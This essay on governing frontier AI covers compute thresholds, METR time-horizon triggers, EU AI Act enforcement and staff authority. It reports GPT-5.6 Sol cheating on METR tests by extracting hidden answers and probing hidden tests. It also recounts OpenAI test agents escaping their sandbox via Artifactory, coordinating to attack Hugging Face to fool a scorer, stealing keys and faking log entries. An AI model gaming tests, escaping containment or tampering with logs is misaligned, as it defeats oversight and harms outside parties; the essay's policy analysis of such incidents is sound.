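Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, matching a model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when governments signed the treaty will take 10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ FLOP after t years. After two years, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency triples each year, or about 2.8 × 10²³ if it increases sixfold each year.

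| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

Estimates of g cover most of this range. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. That is 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year in January 2025. Later work by Epoch researchers, based on combined results from many benchmarks, suggested about 6.

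Real models suggest that the erosion happens in practice. Outside estimates put the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months later, at about 4 × 10²⁴. R1 was clearly better at mathematics and programming, yet it used about a fifth of the compute and would have been legal under a limit of 10²⁵. A fivefold reduction in 22 months is about 2.4-fold a year, and the true efficiency gain was larger because R1 was the better model.

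The table may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. Some of the measured gains seem to come from methods that help mainly in very large runs, so a developer working at 10²³ FLOP may not get the full benefit. A company also can't use a technique that its rivals have kept secret.

A fixed limit can also become too strict. GPT-4 was probably the only released model above 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than thirty, many no longer close to the frontier. If staff had to examine every one, they would spend much of their time on ordinary models, while more capable ones below the limit went unexamined. Scher and colleagues, who would set their limit lower, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities.

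### What does a compute count leave out?

Most of a model's training compute used to go into pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Whether a model exceeds a compute limit can depend on whether the limit counts the compute used to generate these attempts. A model uses roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, and 6 for each token it learns from.

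Suppose pre-training used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has 10¹¹ parameters, generates 10¹³ tokens of attempted answers, and learns from the best tenth of them. Then:

generating: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴

learning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²³

The total is 9.6 × 10²⁴ if only learning counts, which makes the run legal, but 1.16 × 10²⁵ if generating counts too, which puts the developer over the limit. Negotiators could settle this point in the treaty, but they would be writing for the training methods in use when they met.

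Distillation is harder to capture in a compute count. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains some of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to improve several smaller models, one of which beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. A rule could add the large model's compute to the small model's total, but inspectors would then have to find out where the training data came from. If the developer got it from a foreign company's model through an ordinary paid account, even that company might not know its model had been used this way.

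A training limit also does not cover the computation used to run a model. A model often does better if it works on a problem for longer, or if its operator runs hundreds of copies and keeps the best result. An operator could therefore get much more out of a legal model by buying more chips, without starting a training run that the treaty covers.

Compute limits are still useful despite these gaps. Chips are expensive and easier to count than abilities, and compute is one of the few things inspectors can measure while a model is still in training. But even a limit that began as a fair proxy for danger would need regular updates, and whoever made them would have to use judgment.

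### GPT-5.6 Sol and the 16-hour trigger

A threshold based on what models can do would avoid the erosion problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. It gives a model software tasks and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. It then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

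In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The result depends heavily on how evaluators score the model's attempts to cheat. The table applies a hypothetical treaty trigger of 16 hours, or two working days.

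| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% range | Is the estimate above 16 hours? | Is the whole range above 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Unclear |

The model would stay below the trigger if staff counted cheating as failure, but would cross it if they left those attempts out or counted them as successes. The treaty would also have to specify how sure staff must be. Even under METR's standard method, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure is above 16 hours, on a simple reading of the range, and a cautious agency might act on that. An agency that wanted 95% confidence would not act even on the estimate of 71 hours, because the range starts at 13. The upper end, 11,400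 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so it is hardly a measurement.

Cheating made the problem worse, but an earlier METR evaluation was already imprecise. It estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. A trigger set anywhere in that range would have left room to dispute whether the model had crossed it.

The right way to score a model that cheats on a test depends on what governments are worried about. If they fear that AI will take over AI research, they need to know what a model can do without shortcuts, so it is reasonable to count a cheat as a failure, though the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. If they fear that a model will break out of its test environment, its skill at finding weaknesses in that environment is part of the danger, and counting the cheat as a failure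 hides that skill.

Fixing the scoring rule in the treaty would stop staff from choosing one to suit the case, but developers could exploit it. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a company close to the trigger has less reason to train its model not to cheat. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so staff who controlled the prompts could still raise or lower the score without changing the rule.

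METR itself did not consider any of the three numbers robust, and turned to other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged from these that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible way to handle bad data, and a strict trigger would have ruled it out.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An agency's evaluators would need the right to publish without the approval of the company they are testing. They would also have to allow for models that can tell when they are being tested, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

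### Combining numbers with judgment

Negotiators could agree to presume that any training run above the compute limit is dangerous unless the developer shows otherwise, which is how the EU uses its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its model. But it also gives the developer a reason to overwhelm staff with favourable test results, and an agency with few experts may find it hard to say no. The presumption would not cover a distilled model below the limit unless staff could designate it as dangerous.

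Under a gentler design, a training run that crosses the threshold automatically triggers only an inquiry, in which staff must examine the model and report to the council by a deadline. False alarms then do little harm, so governments can accept a low threshold, and a developer gains less by stopping just short of it. But the council could still take a long time to act, even after a quick inquiry, as happened at the IAEA over Iran.

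To deal with erosion, staff could publish a new estimate of g each year and lower the limit to match. The significant quantity is the best argument for a schedule, since experts called the figures provisional in 1977 but nobody had to revisit them by a set date. But staff would then, in effect, be setting the legal limit through their estimate of g. If they assume 3 when the truth is 6, the limit is four times too high after two years, and if they make the opposite mistake, it is four times too low. The treaty could cap each year's cut at a factor of 6, for example, so that governments would know when they signed that the limit could not fall below 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP within two years.

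Each design gives different people a chance to bend the result:

| Design | What developers could do | What staff could do | What governments could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, fixed penalty | Split a run in two, or understate how hard the chips worked | Pick the measuring method that gives the answer they want | Refuse to update the number |
| Presumption of danger | Submit only flattering tests | Accept weak evidence, or reject good evidence | Lobby staff for their own companies |
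| Number opens an inquiry | Delay access to the model | Drag out the inquiry | Ignore the report |
| Scheduled revision | Hide their efficiency gains | Skew the estimate of g | Press staff before each revision |

Cheating by developers is probably easiest to limit when little depends on which side of the line a model falls, which favours the inquiry. Staff bias is easiest to catch if staff publish their method and data before they know whose model they will assess next. The council could require this for both g and the scoring of cheats. Governments are harder to constrain, because a council that ignores a report breaks no rule unless the treaty sets a deadline for it to vote.

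An AI agency could reasonably start with a low compute threshold above which developers must declare a run and staff open an inquiry, and revise it every year within a capped range. Staff would then test the model's abilities and report all the plausible scores, as METR did, with their reasons for preferring one. They would also need the power to open an inquiry below the threshold when they had specific evidence, such as a small model that performed like a much larger one. Governments may resist that power because it restores some of the discretion the threshold was meant to remove. But without it, developers could avoid scrutiny by building more capable models with less compute, which they are already trying to do for commercial reasons.

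## How does the EU divide AI decisions between officials, governments and scientists?

Officials of the European Commission can already examine an advanced AI model, order its developer to make changes, and fine a developer that refuses. Their powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 EU member states. National governments comment on individual cases but don't vote on them, and a panel of independent scientists can make the officials consider a risk they may have overlooked. The EU supervises companies under this law, not states, so an international agency could not copy the whole arrangement. But it is probably the best working example of how staff, governments and scientists can share decisions about AI.

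### Three bodies

| | AI Office | AI Board | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs to it | Commission officials | One representative of each member state | 60 experts, in a personal capacity |
| Who chooses them | The Commission | Each government | The Commission, within national quotas |
| What it can do about a model | Demand information, test the model, prepare orders and fines | Give opinions | Issue alerts, ask the Office to obtain information |
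| Does its view bind? | Yes, once it becomes a Commission decision | No | No, but the Office has to decide what to do about an alert |

The AI Office has no legal independence from the European Commission. Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* quotes the definition, under which any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. Twenty-seven commissioners, one from each member state, lead the Commission. National governments nominate them, and the European Parliament approves them as a group.

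The AI Board meets a few times a year, and the AI Office acts as its secretariat, according to tportal's *Odbor za umjetnu inteligenciju započeo s radom na prihvaćanju AI-ja u Uniji*. Under the AI Act, the Board can give opinions on the scientists' alerts, and the Office must consult it before testing a model. But the Board cannot vote to start, stop or settle a case. If the Commission wanted to fine the French company Mistral AI, France's representative could object but could not block the fine, even with other members' support.

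The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the scientific panel. Members serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for an AI provider. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one country in this group. The Commission appointed the first panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's list includes at least one national of every member state. Eleven of the 60 experts come from outside the group, including two from the United States and one from China.

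The panel depends heavily on the officials it advises. The Commission appoints its chair on the panel's recommendation, and the AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide its secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Experts can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for work the AI Office has requested. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* identifies the Office's lead scientific adviser as Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who is also on the panel's membership list. These arrangements give officials a good deal of influence over what the panel works on, though they don't mean that the scientists will say what officials want to hear.

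### One model's path through the procedure

Suppose an American developer plans to train a model with 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and sell access to it in Europe. The AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger of large-scale harm across the EU. Providers of such models must address dangers including loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

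The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear about the model before it exists. According to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the second deadline is there because developers allocate computing power well in advance.

In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception, for example because training went badly and the model performs no better than much smaller ones. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 52* puts the burden of proof on the developer. If its arguments don't convince the Commission, the model keeps its classification.

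The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. This power covers distilled models that a compute count would miss. The criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.

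Once the Commission has classified the model, the developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. If officials doubt that the developer is doing this, they can take increasingly forceful steps:

- They request documents and information under Article 91.
- If the answers are insufficient, or they want to investigate a systemic risk, they test the model themselves under Article 92. They can hire outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
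- Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can instead accept the developer's promises and make them binding.
- Under Article 101, it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

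The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request for information or refusing access for a test.

The Commission carries out all five steps in the data-centre example except the first, setting the rule. The IAEA's staff only gather facts and make findings. The EU can give its officials this much power because their decisions concern companies, and because a company can go to court if it thinks a decision is wrong.

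### How much force does an alert have?

The scientific panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the Commission should classify it as a systemic risk. An alert needs votes from a majority of all members, at least 31 of the 60, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules could relax this requirement, because the 2025 regulation lets the panel use a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

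The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it first asks the panel for more information, the two weeks don't start until the alert is complete. The Office informs the Board before it acts.

The panel needs fewer votes to ask for evidence than to raise an alarm. If 20 members agree, the expert leading a task can ask the Office to obtain information from a developer. The lower threshold makes sense because a request does less harm to a company. But the Office can refuse if it thinks the request is unnecessary or disproportionate, and it can withhold the answers if it fears a leak.

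The Office must give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for information, but the regulation doesn't expressly require reasons when the Office closes an alert. Closing an alert is the more serious decision, and the one outsiders would most want to check. The panel can't appeal, although nothing stops it from voting for a new alert when it has better evidence.

### Who can change the 10²⁵ threshold?

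The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which updates a law without repeating the full legislative process. It must consult experts from the member states and then notify the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. The change takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

Parliament and the Council each need a large majority to object. Parliament needs 361 of its 720 members, however many attend. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so eight abstentions are enough to prevent it from objecting. This is a reverse majority, and either body can stop the officials on its own. Parliament and the Council can also take the power back altogether or prevent its renewal when the current five-year period ends in 2029.

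An AI agency could use this procedure to update a limit that goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. But the procedure only prevents governments from blocking an update through inaction. If the Commission doesn't want to change the limit, neither Parliament nor the Council can write a delegated act in its place. They would have to wait for the Commission to propose a new law, because the Act sets no fixed date for revising the limit.

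Governments have more control over the rules on how EU bodies work. The Commission needed the approval of a committee of member states to adopt the regulation on the scientific panel. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, thinks governments used that power to obtain the national quotas. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that every small country could supply an expert on the most advanced models. He wanted the Commission to use an exception that lets it leave a country out if the panel would otherwise lack expertise.

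The panel is better than he might have feared. It includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Because the panel has 60 seats, the Commission could satisfy the quotas and still have room for specialists, while a panel of fifteen would have been too small to give every member state a seat.

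### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and has mostly asked questions since then. It was due to add 38 people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests that the Commission sent in August. In one set, it asked developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

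Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's escapes from test environments before the public found out (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By November they were less satisfied. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. On 6 November the Office sent the two companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe.

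The scientists helped to write those questions. They had held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October and met again on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Its account of the November meeting does not mention a qualified alert. So far the panel seems to have had more influence by suggesting questions that officials wanted to ask anyway than by using its formal power. That is a good start for working relations, but the alert is meant for cases in which officials are reluctant to ask.

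*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts testing done before a model goes on the market. But it also requires developers to reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which would be hard to do without controlling how they test it. The Commission has the better argument that the Act applies when a model is already on sale or closely related to one that is, but its argument would be weaker against a developer that used a model only inside its own laboratory. The courts have not settled the question.

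The Board's part has been modest. At its meeting on 18 November, the Commission briefed members on technological developments, and governments compared their experience of enforcing other parts of the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the agenda also included autonomous vehicles and industrial uses of AI. The Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. A chair who stays longer may learn to question officials more effectively, but will not gain any votes.

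An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, just before enforcement began. It delayed most duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 or later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The law kept the designation procedure for general-purpose models. The Office also oversees applications that a developer builds on its own model, and AI inside very large online platforms, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The Office and national authorities share enforcement of a new ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images, which has applied since 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

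### Is the Commission too political to enforce the Act?

The commissioners who could order a recall also negotiate over trade with the United States and want European companies to adopt AI faster. They might be lenient with an American developer to avoid new tariffs, or with a European one because they hope it will succeed. AP notes that EU fines on US technology companies have already annoyed President Trump. Majone saw a similar problem in national regulators who favour domestic firms. The Commission's retreat over Spain's deficit shows that officials with strong formal powers can still give way.

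There are two replies to this. First, the Commission has recently shown some willingness to offend powerful companies. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different digital law, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), although competition cases have years of precedent that is lacking for questions about a model's dangers. Second, somebody has to answer for a decision to remove a product that millions of people use. Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, while a fully independent regulator would be harder to hold responsible. EU case law also limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to an outside agency.

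A better compromise would keep the decision with the Commission but have the Office first publish its technical assessment of a model, with trade secrets removed.

### How much do officials depend on the companies?

In November, three campaign groups, including CeSIA, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Their criticism applies from the start of the procedure. A developer that used 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations but reports 9 × 10²⁴ avoids the presumption, and the Office has no inspectors in American data centres to count the chips.

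The Office has other sources of information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets employees report violations anonymously. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer. Ordinary users can complain about AI applications, but the complaints tool doesn't cover model developers' duties. According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure environments in which to test models itself. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has drafted detailed rules for such tests.

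These measures answer the criticism only in part. Testing can reveal that a model is more capable than its developer claimed, but it can't show how many escapes happened in a private laboratory. Fines for misleading answers may deter a company from lying, and whistleblowers may expose one that does. Neither helps much if, as Virkkunen suggested, the company doesn't know what happened. To find out, the Office would need developers to keep reliable logs and let someone else read them.

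### Would more power for national governments help?

Governments may want to do more than advise, particularly if a model endangers their own power grid or a decision hurts a domestic company. Their representatives on the Board also know things the Commission may not, such as which national systems an AI agent attacked. A vote on each case would give governments a reason to share that information and some responsibility for the outcome.

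It would also recreate the IAEA's problem of governments weighing evidence against alliances. The EU currently lets governments vote on general rules and keeps them out of individual cases. That seems sensible as long as the Office actually consults the Board, because governments that first learn of a danger from the press will soon ask for a veto.

### What could an international agency copy?

The qualified alert would be the easiest part of the EU system to copy. A treaty could let a majority of an independent panel of scientists require the director-general to open an inquiry or explain publicly within two weeks why not. States would give up little, since the panel could neither accuse a government nor stop a training run. But the treaty should improve on the EU's version by paying the scientists for alerts they prepare on their own initiative and giving the panel a few staff. It should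 also protect the scientists from dismissal by officials whose inaction they may criticise.

The EU's burden of proof would also work well for an international agency. The agency could ask for notice before a training run starts and presume that any run above the threshold is dangerous. It could then revise the threshold as the EU does, although the United States and China would probably insist on limiting how much it could change each year.

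The final decisions would be much harder to copy, because they rest on a legal system that no international agency has. The Commission's orders bind companies directly, and national courts help collect its fines. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Judges therefore check the officials' work without a vote by governments. If an international secretariat received the same powers without such a court, a company wrongly accused of hiding a training run would have to rely on its government to complain on its behalf.

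The Commission's power over foreign developers also comes largely from the size of the European market, which has about 450 million people. The Commission can order an American company to withdraw a model from sale in Europe, but it can't seize the model or switch off the computers in Texas that run it. A company that never offers its model to Europeans has much less to lose. An agency's member states could create similar pressure by agreeing to keep a model out of their markets until its developer let the agency's staff test it. That would work best against companies that need foreign customers, and hardly at all against a government training a model for its own use.

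## Do AI's complexity and speed justify giving staff more authority?

AI's speed is a good reason to let staff investigate, publish findings and perhaps order short pauses without waiting for a council. Its complexity is a weaker reason, because it makes both staff and governments more likely to be wrong. Neither speed nor complexity gives staff a special claim to decide which risks the world should accept.

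The argument for a strong secretariat starts with the fact that few governments can examine a frontier model. A UN scientific panel found in July that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Ambassadors from those countries would vote on systems their own governments could not test. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, says that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. British and American government institutes do test frontier models, but only under voluntary agreements with the developers.

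Even a well-briefed council might decide too late. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. If somebody steals a model's weights, for example, a later vote can't get them back. Waiting also favours the developer, who can carry on while governments deliberate. On this view, staff who follow the technology every day should act first, and governments should correct them afterwards if necessary.

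### How much changes between meetings?

The length of task that AI models can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, and about every seven months since 2019, according to METR's measurements. The UN panel says it doubles "every few months", according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*.

The IAEA's board usually meets five times a year, in March, June, September (twice) and November. The OPCW's council usually holds its three regular sessions in March, July and October. If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t ÷ d) over a wait of t months.

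| Wait | Growth if doubling takes 3 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA board, November to March (about 3½ months) | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| OPCW council, October to March (about 5 months) | 3.2 times | 1.6 times |
| One annual conference to the next (12 months) | 16 times | 3.3 times |
| The IAEA board's delay over Iran, 2003 to 2005 (27 months) | 512 times | 14 times |

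At the faster rate, the best models might handle two-hour tasks when the board met in November and four-and-a-half-hour tasks when it met again in March. That is a big change, but a council that understood the subject in November would probably still understand it in March. A model that can handle tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and METR's widely varying scores for GPT-5.6 Sol show how imprecise the measure has become.

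The delay in the last row is more worrying. The board met many times in those 27 months, so the delay came from disagreement among its members rather than from infrequent meetings. A council that put off a decision about AI for that long could end up ruling on technology that developers had stopped using.

States can shorten both kinds of delay without letting staff decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the OPCW's council only 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, and an AI treaty could set similar deadlines for its own council. But a fast vote doesn't help if nobody has told the council about the problem.

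### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It ran the AI agents in sealed environments, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

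METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents already had a way to generate the answers. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The dates in the table come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. The last column counts from 11 July, when agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

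| Date | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to a test run, which they decide not to stop | 14 before |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that somebody or something has taken control of Artifactory | 6 before |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after closing the known holes | 4 before |
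| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI system has attacked it | 5 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |
| 29 July | Outside researchers arrive at OpenAI | 18 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports | 46 after |

The OPCW's council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July, so an AI agency's council on the same calendar would have been meeting that week. Agents had reached the internet on 8 July, but the council would not have known. On the IAEA's calendar, the council's next meeting after the attack would have been in September, when governments could already have read the outside review. Waiting for a scheduled meeting would not have delayed a considered verdict on this incident by much.

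It would have been far too slow for the decisions that might have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff let a test run continue on 27 June, and the company restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had seized control of Artifactory. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A director-general who could order a pause might have kept the tests shut down until somebody independent had checked the repairs. This is the best evidence for giving staff emergency powers.

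But a power to pause would have been useless unless staff had also heard about the alerts. Even then, they might not have understood them, because OpenAI says its own incident response leaders did not see the significance of the message board at the time. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

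Working out who was responsible also depended on sharing information. When Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, the company still didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already cancelled two of them and that its records contained an OpenAI address. An agency that received confidential incident reports from both companies might have made the connection a few days sooner, without needing any authority over governments.

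### Who holds the evidence?

The outside review was quick largely because OpenAI invited it, but OpenAI also set its limits. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its planned repairs. They could not run the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

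The researchers at first had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI later expanded to about 1,300. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding. The review would have been noticeably worse if OpenAI had stopped at the first batch. METR found no sign that the company had edited the transcripts, and says that OpenAI removed nothing important from the report apart from the removals noted in the text. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that some of its drafting decisions were influenced by worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

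An agency with a legal right to enter a company without an invitation would still need the company's engineers to explain where the records were and what was missing from them. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That access would make the agency much less dependent on the engineers, but companies would probably resist it because their training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets.

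Nuclear inspectors can take a sample and measure it in their own laboratory, while AI inspectors would often read logs kept by the company. In this case, the agents had also tried to tamper with the logs. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, although the ones it found were small and easy to spot. It could not rule out that agents had edited some records without leaving a trace.

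Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data in an early draft chart and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. A secretariat that used AI companies' own products to inspect them would have the same problem.

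An agency might not be able to use commercial models to analyse an attack. Hugging Face tried them first, but their safety filters blocked its requests for containing real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. An agency would do well to have such a model ready in advance.

Hiring people from the laboratories would help staff know what to ask for, but it could also make them more sympathetic to former colleagues or to a company they hoped to join later. Even so, a council of governments would be no better at judging the evidence, because governments would depend on the same companies for it, and most would have fewer people who could tell when an answer was incomplete.

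### Would staff know much more than governments?

Even with better access, staff would still have to decide what a test result means. After the attack, OpenAI created a test of how often a model breaks into the computer systems around it while attempting ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

Both results could be correct. The lower one is more relevant to ordinary customers, and the higher one to what might happen inside a laboratory or after a theft. An evaluator who published only one could make the model look safe or alarming. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, in which case both results would be too reassuring.

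In the earlier model of delegation, a council gains by letting staff decide if b² + R < V, where b is the staff's bias, R is the staff's error, and V is the council's own uncertainty. The bias it can tolerate therefore depends on the gap between V and R. Suppose that V is 0.20 and R is 0.02 for a familiar technology. The gap is 0.18, so the council can accept a bias of up to √0.18, or about 0.42. For AI, V might be 0.33 and R might be 0.15. The gap is still 0.18, so AI's complexity has not strengthened the case for delegating. If R were 0.25, the tolerable bias would fall to about 0.28, and the council should be warier of delegating than it was with the familiar technology.

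These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of a strong secretariat have to show that staff would understand AI much better than diplomats do, not just that diplomats don't understand it. Staff probably would on questions they can answer from records and measurements, such as how many chips a developer used or when an agent first reached the internet. It is much less clear that they would be better at predicting how a model will behave after millions of people start using it. Staff should therefore have more authority over the first kind of question than the second.

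### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose staff estimate a 5% chance that criminals could use an unreleased model to shut down hospitals, and no council member disputes the estimate. The developer's home government wants to allow the release because it expects new jobs and medicines, while a country with poorly defended hospitals wants to stop it. More knowledge of AI would not settle this disagreement about who should bear the risk and who should benefit. Critics of powerful secretariats say that officials have no mandate to settle it, because voters can't remove them.

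The usual reply is that staff can make findings and leave the response to governments. In this example, staff would report the 5% and the council would decide about the release. That works well when staff report the probability itself, but less well when they have to say whether the model is "dangerous", because the answer depends on how they weigh a false alarm against a missed danger.

Let F be the harm done by a false alarm and M the harm done by missing a real danger. If the chance of danger is p, an alarm does less expected harm than silence when

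p × M > (1 − p) × F

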